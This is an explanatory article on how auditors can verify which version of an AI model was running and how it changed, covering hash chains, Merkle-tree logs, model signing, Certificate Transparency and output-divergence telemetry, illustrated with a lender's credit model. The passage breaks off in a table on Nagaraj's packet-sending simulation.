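# Verifiable records of an AI model's state: what snapshots, change proofs and telemetry let an auditor establish afterwards

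## What is recorded about a model, and what would make the record trustworthy?

Verifiable records of an AI model's state are logs, stored copies and proofs that let an outsider establish afterwards which version of a model was running and how it came to differ from earlier versions. They are needed because a developer can retrain a deployed model, adjust it on new data or replace it, and an auditor arriving months later can examine only what someone kept. The methods come from cryptography, secure hardware and financial auditing, and most of the schemes built for machine learning are only a few years old.

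For example, a lender might score loan applications with a machine-learning model that an independent team validated in January. The lender keeps training the model on live repayment data, and in June the lender refuses an applicant, who blames the model. The version described in the January report may no longer exist. To investigate the refusal, an auditor needs the version that was running at that moment, evidence that ties the refusal to that version, a record of the changes between the January version and that one, and the applicant's data as the system received them.

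US bank regulators expect most validation to happen before a model is first used. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers conventional statistical and non-generative AI models, adds that the timing of later validation depends on how often and how far a model changes. Following this guidance therefore requires a way to tell how often and how far the model has changed. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) calls the period between a model's last formal validation and its current state the "Continuous Validation Gap" and argues that it widens as models learn faster.

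Something close to the lender's case happened at Upstart Network, a US company whose model banks use to approve and price consumer loans. Upstart and two advocacy groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to examine the model for discrimination. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) identified an alternative that would probably have served Upstart's business needs with smaller disparities for Black applicants. Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished, so the firm could only recommend applying the same method to current and future versions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had also promised not to bring fair-lending charges over the algorithm, on condition that Upstart report significant changes in advance. In April 2022 Upstart reported many new variables, the bureau wanted time to evaluate them, and Upstart asked to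 end the arrangement. The problem in both episodes was that the model changed faster than outsiders could examine it, not that records were falsified.

### Snapshot, delta and telemetry

An auditor wants to determine the model state, which is everything needed to continue or reproduce the model's computation. Its core is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Large language models have billions of weights, but suppose the lender's model has four. It multiplies each of the applicant's figures (rescaled to small numbers) by the matching weight, adds the results, and approves the application if the total is 0.15 or more.

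| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in January | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Weights after one update | 0.50 | −0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Delta | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.02 |

Each of the first two rows is a snapshot, a stored copy of the state at one moment. "Snapshot" can also mean a short cryptographic value that stands in for the copy. The bottom row is the delta, the difference between two states. Telemetry is what the training software reports about the step. For example, it might report that the loss, a measure of the model's error, fell from 0.41 to 0.39, and that the update had a size of 0.063, the square root of 0.06² + 0.02².

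An applicant whose figures are 1, 2, 1 and 1 scores 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.20 in January and gets the loan. After the update, the same applicant scores 0.50 − 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.10 and does not get it. An auditor can work this out from both snapshots, or from the January snapshot and the delta, but not from the telemetry alone. An update that added 0.06 to the income weight and 0.02 to the savings weight would also have a size of 0.063, but it would have raised the applicant's score to 0.28.

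### Why weights alone do not reproduce training

To rerun the June refusal, an auditor needs the June weights and the software around them. To check where those weights came from is harder. Nagaraj writes the update of a self-adapting model as

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηₜ ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ) + ξₜ

Wₜ stands for the weights at step t, Bₜ for the batch of data at that step, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate ηₜ sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction, and ξₜ is random noise. Even in this simplified form, the next weights depend on the data, the learning rate and the noise as well as the old weights.

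Most real optimizers, the routines that apply the updates, also store information about earlier updates. Suppose the lender's optimizer adds nine-tenths of its previous step to each new one. The debt weight last moved by −0.06, so −0.054 carries over. If the new batch contributes a further −0.02, the weight goes from −0.36 to −0.434. An auditor who restarts from the saved weights alone misses the carry-over and gets −0.38, even though both runs start from the same weights and use the same data.

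Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a system for auditing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that a client has outsourced. A complete state in their system consists of the trainable weights, two running averages that the optimizer keeps for each weight, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the data. If any of these is left out, a rerun can diverge from the original run even though the saved weights look plausible. *CropCop* (2026), a paper on a plant-disease classifier, gives a similar list. Its training ran on a free service that cut sessions off after a time limit, so the saved state had to be full enough to keep an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment".

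Even a full record of a model's state may not let an auditor reproduce a computation exactly, because computers round and the order of addition can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same result each time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result bit for bit on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" of most machine-learning software provides only determinism. Random numbers also vary with hardware, since a CPU and two brands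 of graphics chip generate three different sequences from the same seed.

The order of the data also has to be controlled, because with conventional loading software it changes with the number of machines working in parallel. For Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, Donaghy and colleagues fixed a single order and saved a small record of the run's position in it: how many documents the run had taken from each source, how many passes it had made through each, the exact state of the generator that mixes the sources, and the partly filled window of text in the buffer. With these controls, an outsider can repeat one step of the run on ordinary hardware, which would not have been possible with only the published weights, data and recipe.

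### The system around the weights

The lender's decisions depend on more than the model's weights. If the lender keeps the January weights but raises the approval threshold from 0.15 to 0.25, the applicant who scored 0.20 is refused the loan, while any record of the weights stays the same.

Upstart's model had such layers. The company applied overlays and adjustments to the model's output, and its bank partners added their own approval criteria. Relman Colfax measured disparities with and without the overlays, and restricted the data to applicants whom at least one bank could have accepted, to attribute the results to Upstart's model rather than the banks' rules. Relman Colfax could separate the layers because it had data for each one.

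Systems built on language models have even more layers. An operator places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's input. Filters block or rewrite inputs and outputs, routing software chooses among several models, and the model may call tools such as a search engine or a credit-bureau lookup. Any of these can change while the weights stay the same. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists tracking such systems as an unsolved problem. It describes a public registry of versions as one idea, but says it is unclear what information the registry should hold or how anyone would verify it. At a minimum, each of the lender's decisions would need a record of the threshold, overlays and software version in force, as well as the identity of the weights.

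### Who keeps the record, and what each party hides

The provider, which in the example is the lender, runs the model and makes the records. The Federal Reserve notes that banks might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, so a lender that buys its model from a vendor may know little more about it than the auditor does. The auditor checks the records instead of taking the provider's word. The applicant, who wants a fair decision, also has a stake in the audit, and often a regulator does too.

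Nagaraj points out that a firm that must halt its model for revalidation whenever it reports a material change has an incentive to change the model without reporting it. A provider also wants to keep its weights and training data secret, since they are valuable and a competitor could copy them. Applicants want their financial details kept private. The auditor needs to keep her test cases and her choice of training steps to check secret, because a lender that knew them could behave well on those alone. Xia and colleagues deal with this by having the provider seal all its records before anyone draws the random numbers that select the steps to check.

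Full disclosure to a trusted auditor would settle many of these conflicts, and some schemes assume it. Xia and colleagues let their auditor inspect the model, the saved states and the training batches, and they say their system cannot detect collusion between the provider and the auditor. Relman Colfax worked on similar terms. It gave the parties a confidential report and published a version without the commercially sensitive parts. If a provider will not open its files to anyone, the auditor has to rely on cryptography or special hardware.

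### The tools, and what each one assumes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If the lender sends the auditor the hash of its model's weights in January, she can hash the file she receives in June and compare the two strings. Changing a single weight from −0.30 to −0.31 produces a completely different string. The comparison is reliable only if the hash function remains unbroken and the auditor kept the January string where the lender could not replace it.

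A commitment fixes data without revealing them. A plain hash can reveal data that are easy to guess, because anyone can hash every plausible approval threshold, for example, and see which one matches. Providers therefore usually hash the data together with a long random number, called the salt. Xia and colleagues use 256 random bits for each training step. The provider later "opens" the commitment by disclosing the data and the salt. The provider cannot substitute different data as long as finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible, and outsiders learn nothing about the data before the opening as long as the salt stays secret.

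A digital signature shows who signed a record and whether anyone else has altered it since. The lender signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check is reliable only if the private key has not leaked and the public key really belongs to the lender. A signature does not prove when a record was signed, because the lender can sign a record in June and date it February.

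A Merkle tree commits to many records with a single hash, called the root. Software hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only the root remains. If the auditor holds the root, the lender can later prove that a particular record was in the set by supplying one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 for a million records. The proof relies on the same assumptions as the hash function, and on the auditor having the right root. Tamper-evident logs use these trees and hash chains, in which each record contains the hash of the previous one.

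A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince the auditor that a statement about committed data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The lender could prove that no weight moved by more than 0.1 between two committed states without showing any of the weights. The guarantee depends on the mathematics of the proof system and covers only the encoded statement. If the lender proved the limit for two committed files but ran a third in production, the proof would still be valid. Reuel and colleagues report that the computation these proofs require is an obstacle to using them on larger models.

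A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrators. It can hash the code and data it loads and sign the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The auditor can conclude from it that a genuine chip loaded a particular program and set of weights, provided that she trusts the manufacturer and that no attacker has extracted the key or broken the isolation. She still has to find out whether the program does what the lender claims. Reuel and colleagues see promise in the idea, but they found that existing hardware lacked the firmware for it and that the overhead might be prohibitive at the largest scales.

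### Four tests of a record

Financial auditors have long had to rely on information produced by the company they are auditing. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the US board that oversees auditors, directs them to test the accuracy and completeness of this information, or the company's controls over both, and to judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. With digital records, an auditor also needs to check for later alteration. The four tests are therefore integrity (nobody has altered the record since it was made), accuracy (it was true when made), completeness (nothing is missing) and relevance (it bears on the question asked).

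The lender's log can pass one of these and fail the next. Suppose that in February the lender wants to avoid a revalidation, so it records the size of the update as 0.010 when it was really 0.063. It hashes the entry and sends the hash to the auditor the same day. In June the hashes match, so the record has integrity, but the figure is still wrong. Xia and colleagues note that sealing their own records doesn't make them true either, so their auditor recomputes a sample of steps from saved states. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a random audit of this kind caught a false report of an update's size.

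Even if every entry is true, the log may be incomplete. Suppose that for one week in June the lender sent a tenth of its applications, including the refused applicant's, to a trial model that it never entered in the log. The auditor would find an accurate, unaltered record of the main model and examine the wrong model. Serial numbers and hash chains can reveal that someone removed an entry from the middle of a log, but not that an entry was never made. To detect the trial model, she needs a count from outside the log, such as the number of decisions that applicants received, to compare with the number that the log accounts for.

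Suppose finally that the log covers every model and every update, with a hash of the weights, the time and the true size of the change. An auditor can then tell which version refused the applicant, but not whether that version scored people with debts lower than before, because an update of size 0.063 can lower an applicant's score or raise it. Nagaraj argues that the distance between two sets of weights is an inadequate primary measure, because a large change in the weights can leave the outputs almost the same while a small one in a sensitive direction can alter them a great deal. He would instead log the change in the model's outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. Even that is relevant to the refusal only if the test inputs include someone who resembles the applicant.

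## How can an auditor tell that past entries have not been altered?

An auditor can detect a change to an old record if she holds a hash that depends on the record and that she received before the change. A separate hash for each record would be enough, but a provider may produce a great many records, and an auditor may hold only some of the hashes. Designers of tamper-evident logs therefore link the hashes so that one recent hash depends on every earlier record.

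### A hash chain of model states

Nagaraj proposes a record of this kind for models that keep learning, which he calls the Merkle Weight Chain. It starts with the hash of the validated model's weights and adds one hash per update:

h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ, hₜ₋₁, Hash(Bₜ))

Suppose the lender updates its model every night. On the first night, its software hashes the new weights together with the starting value h₀ and the hash of that night's repayment data. The result is h₁. On the second night, it hashes the new weights together with h₁ and the hash of the new data, which gives h₂. If the lender later changes the weights on file for the first night, recomputing h₁ gives a different result. Because each hash is an input to the next, h₂ and every later hash change too.

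Nagaraj tested this on a ten-step chain, using the standard hash function SHA3-256 and a small classifier with 24 weights. He added 0.01 to the weights at step 3 and recomputed the chain from there. All eight hashes from step 3 to step 10 changed, and the original and altered versions of the last hash differed in about half their bits. Any sound hash function would give this result, so the test confirms that the construction works as the formula implies. It does not show whether an auditor in practice would have anything to compare the altered chain with.

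The chain also leaves out part of the model state, because its hashes depend on the weights and the batches but not on the optimizer's stored values, the random-number state or the position in the data. An auditor needs all three to rerun a training step, but the lender could alter its copies without changing any hash. Adding their hash to each link would make such changes detectable and add very little overhead.

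### Why the last hash is not enough

Nagaraj concludes that the auditor "need only verify the chain tip", meaning the last hash, to confirm the whole history, but his proof assumes that she already has the genuine last hash. If she first asks for the chain in June, the lender can change the February weights, recompute every hash from then on and give her a consistent chain for the altered history. This takes no secret key or retraining, only the time to run the hash function over the later states. The simulated cheat in the ten-step test rebuilt the chain this way, and Nagaraj detected the change only because he had kept the original last hash.

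His full design deals with the problem by having the software send each log entry, which holds the hash and some telemetry, to an append-only store on the auditor's side. A chain that the lender rebuilt in June would then not match a hash that arrived in February. The early delivery protects the February record here. The auditor would have caught the change just as well if the lender had sent a separate, unlinked hash every night.

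Linking lets the auditor keep one hash instead of many, which is the advantage Nagaraj gives for it. The saving is small, since a 256-bit hash is 32 bytes and ten years of nightly hashes would fill about 117 kilobytes. Linking is more useful if some deliveries fail, because any later hash that arrives also covers the entries whose hashes were lost.

Neither method protects the record of what has happened since the last delivery. In Nagaraj's design, the software sends an entry only after the model's outputs have changed by a set amount. If the model changes slowly, a long time could pass between deliveries, and the lender could rewrite the intermediate states during that time.

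### Keeping the old states

An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a file is the right one, but she can't recover the file from it. If the lender has deleted the February weights, the February hash shows only that some file with that hash existed. She can't rerun the decision to refuse the applicant or show that the lender deleted the weights on purpose. Nagaraj considers it infeasible to store or transmit every state of a model with billions of weights, so most hashes in his chain would refer to states that nobody has kept.

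This chain is more vulnerable to missing states than it needs to be, because the formula puts the full weights into every link. Suppose the auditor holds only h₁₀ and wants to check state 3. She can compute h₃ from the weights at step 3, the previous hash and the hash of the batch. But to get from h₃ to h₁₀ she needs the complete weights for every step from 4 to 10, and she cannot finish if any are missing. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, every state takes up 14 gigabytes. A year of nightly updates would take about 5 terabytes, which a bank could store, but a year of updates every minute would take more than 7 petabytes.

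There are two easy ways around this. The auditor can keep every hash, in which case she checks state 3 against h₃ directly and needs no later weights. Or the lender can hash the weights first and put the short result into the link:

hₜ = Hash(Hash(Wₜ), hₜ₋₁, Hash(Bₜ))

The auditor can then follow the chain with 64 bytes per step, and needs full weights only for the states she wants to examine.

### From a chain to a tree

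Despite its name, the Merkle Weight Chain is a simple chain of hashes, not a Merkle tree. Each hash has one predecessor, so checking an old entry against the latest hash means going through every entry in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach developed a tree for tamper-evident logs. They assume that the log keeper is untrustworthy and that auditors will challenge it. The log keeper must be able to prove that a particular entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with what auditors saw earlier. In their tests, the system could handle more than 1,750 new entries or 8,000 audits a second, far more than nightly updates need.

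*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, defines both proofs for nearly the same tree. In a log with eight of the lender's records, H(3) is the hash of record 3, H(3–4) is the hash of H(3) and H(4) together, and so on up to the root.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H(1–8) |
| Groups of four | H(1–4), H(5–8) |
| Pairs | H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6), H(7–8) |
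| Single records | H(1), H(2), H(3), H(4), H(5), H(6), H(7), H(8) |

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. Suppose the auditor holds the root H(1–8) and wants to check record 3. The lender sends her the record and three hashes: H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–8). She hashes the record to get H(3), combines it with H(4) to get H(3–4), combines H(1–2) with that to get H(1–4), and combines the result with H(5–8). If the final hash matches the root she holds, record 3 is in the log in exactly this form. She does not need to see the other seven records.

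A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor holds a root from when the log had six records, which is the hash of H(1–4) and H(5–6). The log now has eight records, and the lender sends the new root with H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). The auditor hashes the first two together and checks the result against her old root. Then she combines H(5–6) with H(7–8), combines H(1–4) with the result, and checks that against the new root. If the lender had changed record 3, H(1–4) would differ between the old and new trees, so one of her two checks would fail whichever value the lender sent.

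The input to H(3–4) is two hashes in a row, which a dishonest log keeper could present as a record. To prevent this, the specification by Laurie and colleagues requires the software to put one byte in front of the data when it hashes a record and a different byte when it hashes a pair.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. The 20 hashes needed for a million entries total 640 bytes, and a consistency proof for a log of that size contains at most 21 hashes. An auditor would need about 64 megabytes to connect the first entry of a million-entry chain with the last, even with the shortened links. Google's *Log details* lists an archived log of Android apps with 1,797,152 entries, so an inclusion proof for one of them takes at most 21 hashes.

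A single lender that updates its model once a night adds only 365 links to the chain each year, so an auditor can check the whole chain and gains little from a tree. A tree is worth the extra work when many providers share a log, or when a provider logs every decision as well as every update.

### Two readers with different histories

A consistency proof connects two roots held by the same reader, so it can't rule out that another reader holds different ones. The lender could keep two logs, showing the auditor one that omits an awkward update in March and the regulator one that includes it. Entries would only be added to each log, so both readers' checks would succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat auditing by showing clients inconsistent views. Their specification therefore treats each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedies to other work.

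The basic remedy is for readers to compare the roots they have received. If the auditor and the regulator hold different roots for the log at 150 entries, at least one of them has seen a false history. If the lender signed both roots, the signatures are evidence against it. Readers can also rely on witnesses, outside parties who check that each new root is consistent with the last one they saw before signing it. A reader who accepts only roots signed by several witnesses can be misled only if enough of them collude with the lender or make the same mistake.

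*Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extended the idea to services that keep their own histories and do not trust one another. Each service links its timeline to the others'. If the lender and a credit bureau each recorded the latest root of the other's log in their own, neither could rewrite its past without contradicting a record the other held.

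Nagaraj compares his chain to a blockchain without the network of participants who agree on a single version. The auditor is the only outside verifier, which makes the system simpler to run. But if she loses her copies or colludes with the lender, nobody else can tell the genuine chain from a rebuilt one. Sending copies to even one other party, such as the regulator, would greatly reduce that risk.

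### Establishing dates

A hash chain shows the order of its entries but not their dates. Entry 8 contains the hash of entry 7, so the lender must have made entry 8 later, but it could have made both on the same afternoon in June. In Nagaraj's design, the provider's own software timestamps the log entries, so the auditor can more safely rely on the time her server received the hash. If she might have to convince a court or a regulator, an independent timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time.

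Such a timestamp shows that the entry existed by that date, but the lender could have prepared it weeks before. To show that the entry wasn't made before a given date, the lender has to include something that nobody could have known in advance, such as the root that a busy public log published that morning. If an entry contains Monday morning's root and a timestamping service signed its hash on Monday evening, the lender made the entry on Monday. The weights that the entry refers to may still be older.

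### What Certificate Transparency has taught

The largest test of these ideas so far is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record website certificates as certificate authorities issue them. Browsers rely on these certificates to confirm that a site's encryption key is genuine. In 2011 attackers compromised one authority, DigiNotar, and used it to issue fraudulent certificates. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency in response, and Google launched the first log in 2013. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018, and desktop Firefox since February 2025. *RFC 9162* describes a second version of the protocol, which the industry has not adopted, but the deployed logs also use Merkle trees.

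Laurie and colleagues say that a log lets interested parties discover a bad certificate but does not prevent anyone from issuing one. Discovery is possible because a website's owner knows which certificates she requested and can look for others in her name. An auditor of a lender's model log can check that the entries have not changed, but judging whether they are the right entries is much harder, because nobody outside the lender knows which versions should be there.

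Nearly all certificates are logged because browsers reject those that aren't. After the certificate authority Symantec was found to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, Chrome's developers sanctioned it by requiring logging for all its new certificates from June 2016, almost two years before the general rule. Nothing comparable forces a lender to log its models, because an unlogged model can still approve and refuse loans.

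Browsers rely on less than the full proofs. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, currently up to 24 hours. Sachde, in a proposal to run logs on secure hardware, points out that browsers do not check every promise against the log. They trust the operators and ask for promises from two logs, so that one dishonest operator cannot hide a certificate alone. The proofs make a stricter check possible, but at the scale of the web most everyday assurance comes from having more than one operator.

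Running the logs has also caused practical problems. The volume of certificates strained the logs, so operators now split them by certificate expiry date. Some logs have published inconsistent lists of the authorities they accept. Because the entries are public, they have also exposed the names of companies' internal servers. A public log of model hashes would keep the weights secret, but competitors could still see how often a lender changes its model.

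### Where models and their software are logged now

Developers have begun to use the same tools for model files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing a model. The Open Source Security Foundation published it with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The signing software lists every file in the model's bundle with its hash and signs the list. Besides the weights, the bundle can contain configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. If the lender kept its approval threshold in one of these files, raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 would invalidate the signature, but the same change in a separate database would not.

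The format does not require a log. Maruseac and colleagues also allow signing with a plain key pair, a self-signed certificate or a company's private certificate system. These methods show who signed the files, but they leave no public record of the signing and no independent record of when it happened.

The recommended way to sign a model uses a public transparency log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works in the first full release of the signing software. The developer's training system identifies itself to Sigstore, an open-source signing service, and receives a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model. The software stores the signature and certificate in the log and keeps the inclusion proof with the model. Anyone who downloads the model can still check it after the certificate expires. IBM signs files of its Granite models this way, and IBM's *Signature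 verification* gives users the command to confirm that the signature belongs to an IBM identity.

Sigstore presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name, since the company can watch the log for signatures it did not authorise. In the lender's case, the company itself is under suspicion. The log helps the auditor there by recording which files the lender signed, and roughly when, in a place the lender does not control. If the lender signed each night's version and someone kept the files, the auditor would have most of what she needs to detect a later substitution.

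In a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that this kind of signing covers stored model files but not the model's answers or the origin of its training data. A signed bundle may include a dataset along with the model, but the signature shows only that the signer put them together, and the model may have been trained on other data. The signature also doesn't show whether the signed model is the one that answers users.

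Apple logs the software around its models on Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for Apple devices. In its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish measurements (in effect, hashes) of all code running on these servers in an append-only log. It also promised to release the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or once the relevant update is available if that is sooner. Outsiders may therefore have only the hash for up to 90 days, but they can later check that the released software matches it. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can use the company's research tools to list and download the releases and check the log's consistency.

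Apple's design also relies on the user's device to reject unlogged software, much as a browser rejects unlogged certificates. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose reported software matches a logged release can read it. As long as those reports are genuine, Apple cannot process users' requests with unlogged software. The published images contain the operating system, applications and other executable code. Apple states that model files have the same integrity protection as code, which is a weaker commitment than publishing the weights.

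Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the system's extension to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware there and has promised to publish all binaries, the program files that the machines run. The full set of protections was due to be phased in over a summer preview period.

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, was at an earlier stage when the security firm NCC Group reviewed it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) include a statement from Google that it publishes hashes of the servers' application binaries in a ledger before those binaries handle any traffic. Google planned a later release that would let outside experts inspect the evidence connecting these hashes to the running servers. It also tracks valid software images in an internal transparency log. Anderson and colleagues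 found strong protection against a single malicious employee, but concluded that Google as a whole could still get around the safeguards by having its central control system authorise a modified server. An internal log offers outsiders little protection in that situation, because Google would be both authorising the change and keeping the log.

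## What should be logged when every state cannot be kept?

Training software usually holds each weight of a model as a 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes. The two running averages that the widely used Adam optimizer keeps for each weight take another 4 bytes each. A full training state therefore takes about 12 bytes per weight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on the software behind the Olmo language models, reports a saved state of this kind for a model with 166.7 billion weights, and it takes up about 2,000 GB. For a model with 7 billion weights, the figures are:

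| | One step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full training state, 12 bytes per weight | 84 GB | 840 TB |
| Weights alone, 2 bytes each, as used to answer requests | 14 GB | 140 TB |
| Hash of the state | 32 bytes | 320 KB |

The size of the full state depends on the number formats, but its hash is always 32 bytes. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the full state as at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, or 98 GB here, because the saved state also includes a 16-bit copy of the weights. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a setup with 16-bit optimizer values, which would need 56 GB.

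One compromise is to keep a full state every 100 steps, which would take 8.4 TB, and only hashes for the steps in between. An auditor could then recover a missing state only by rerunning the training from the last full state kept before it.

### Storing only the changes

Between full snapshots, a provider could store only the changes from each state to the next. Some reinforcement learning systems already compute these changes to keep two groups of machines in sync. One group trains the model while the other generates answers with it, so the second group needs new weights after every update.

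The deltas are small for the 16-bit weights used to answer requests and large for the 32-bit weights used in training. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both on a model with 30 billion parameters. From one update to the next, only 0.6% to 0.7% of the 16-bit weights changed, compared with more than 99% of the 32-bit weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains the difference. The 16-bit format can register a change only if it is at least roughly 0.8% of the weight's value, and most updates are smaller than that. They build up in the 32-bit copy until the total is large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

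An update that changes 0.6% of a 7-billion-weight model changes 42 million weights. Storing the new value and position of each changed weight takes 6 bytes, so a delta takes about 250 MB. 10,000 deltas take 2.5 TB, compared with 140 TB for 10,000 complete copies of the 16-bit weights. With these deltas an auditor could rebuild the exact weights the lender used when it refused the applicant in June and rerun the decision. She couldn't rerun the training, which needs the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's values. The saving would be smaller for a lender whose updates changed a larger share of the weights than reinforcement learning typically does.

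Deltas have to be complete and in order. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) points out that each delta can be applied to only one starting version, and that an error in one persists into every later version. Occasional full snapshots limit how far an error spreads, and a hash of each version lets the auditor check that she has rebuilt it correctly.

### Nagaraj's log packet

Nagaraj would send the auditor far less than this. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proves for logs in general that any summary that discards part of a history makes some questions unanswerable. If two histories produce the same summary, nobody can tell from the summary which one happened. A provider therefore has to choose what to log based on the questions an auditor is likely to ask.

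The full packet in Nagaraj's design has six fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model state hash | The latest value in the hash chain |
| Quadratic variation | Running total of the squared random movement of the weights |
| Cumulative drift | Sum of the changes in the model's outputs, update by update |
| Alarm statistic | How far recent changes in the outputs have exceeded a normal level |
| Lyapunov value | Half the squared distance from the current weights to the nearest validated weights |
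| Timestamp | The time of the packet |

A packet takes 72 bytes if each number is stored in 8 bytes. The hash identifies the state, the timestamp gives its time, and the other four fields describe how the model has changed.

Quadratic variation measures only the random part of learning, such as the variation from drawing one batch of data instead of another. Steady movement in one direction adds nothing to it. In a simulation, Nagaraj measured a total within 0.56% of the theoretical value, but he had generated the noise himself and could add it up separately. A lender's software has access only to the whole update, so it would have to estimate the random part from differences between batches.

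The Lyapunov value is easier to calculate. If the January weights are the only validated ones, the lender's update of size 0.063 gives a value of half the square of 0.063, or about 0.002. Nagaraj would halt the model if this value failed to shrink as his stability rule requires. Under the simplest version of the rule, the first update away from the January weights would be a violation. The rule is therefore usable only if somebody defines a wider region of acceptable weights, but validators normally approve a single model.

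### Measuring the change in outputs

The drift and alarm fields both depend on how much the model's outputs change. Nagaraj measures this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The lender and the auditor agree on a fixed reference set of inputs when they validate the model. After each update, the software runs them through the new version and calculates

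δₜ = Σᵢ Σᵧ pₜ₋₁(y | xᵢ) ln [ pₜ₋₁(y | xᵢ) / pₜ(y | xᵢ) ]

Here pₜ(y | xᵢ) is the probability that version t assigns to outcome y for input xᵢ. If an update to the lender's model lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repaying from 60% to 50%, her contribution is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. An applicant whose estimate doesn't change contributes zero.

Nagaraj compared this measure with distance in weights on a classifier with 24 parameters, using a reference set of 80 inputs. He changed the weights by the same distance in two directions, the one in which the model's error rose fastest and one at right angles to it. The divergences were 0.0194 and 0.0085 at a distance of 0.1, and 2.00 and 0.84 at a distance of 1.0. A log of weight distance would have shown the two changes as equal, although the first changed the outputs 2.28 to 2.39 times as much as the second across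 the four distances he tried.

He cautions that the ratio depends on the configuration. Elsewhere in the paper he writes that equal weight changes can differ tenfold in their effect, a larger difference than this study found. Results from a classifier with 24 parameters are also weak evidence about a language model with billions, but experiments on larger models support the general point.

*MixSD* (2026) examined how language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters lose earlier abilities when they learn new facts. Across about 40 saved versions of each model, the loss of abilities correlated only weakly with the size of the weight change (0.34, 0.02 and 0.10). It correlated more strongly with a measure of whether the change pointed in directions to which the model is sensitive (0.56, 0.82 and 0.57).

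*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example of the practical consequences, from a model that matches images with text. Among training runs that had learned a new task about equally well, the one selected by weight change retained only 23.0% of its earlier performance, when 86.2% was attainable.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested how closely output divergence tracks forgetting. They trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The divergence between the outputs of the original and retrained networks accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change each accounted for 34% to 58%. In their experiments with language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

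Greater divergence doesn't always go with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that forgetting increased with divergence on one dataset but often decreased on another. However, the study had only six results for each combination of model and task.

Output divergence is therefore a better measure than weight distance, but a small divergence on one set of inputs doesn't show that little has changed on others. Nagaraj recommends a reference set that covers the main ways inputs vary, with extra cases where decisions have serious consequences. For the lender, that would include applicants with high debts who score close to the approval threshold. The lender knows this set, so when a provider is under suspicion, Nagaraj adds a second set that the auditor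 keeps secret.

### Sending a packet only after enough change

Nagaraj's software would calculate δₜ after every update, but send a packet only when the total since the last packet passed a threshold. He simulated 500 updates of the small classifier with a threshold of 0.005:

| Model | Learning rate | Packets | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0 | – |
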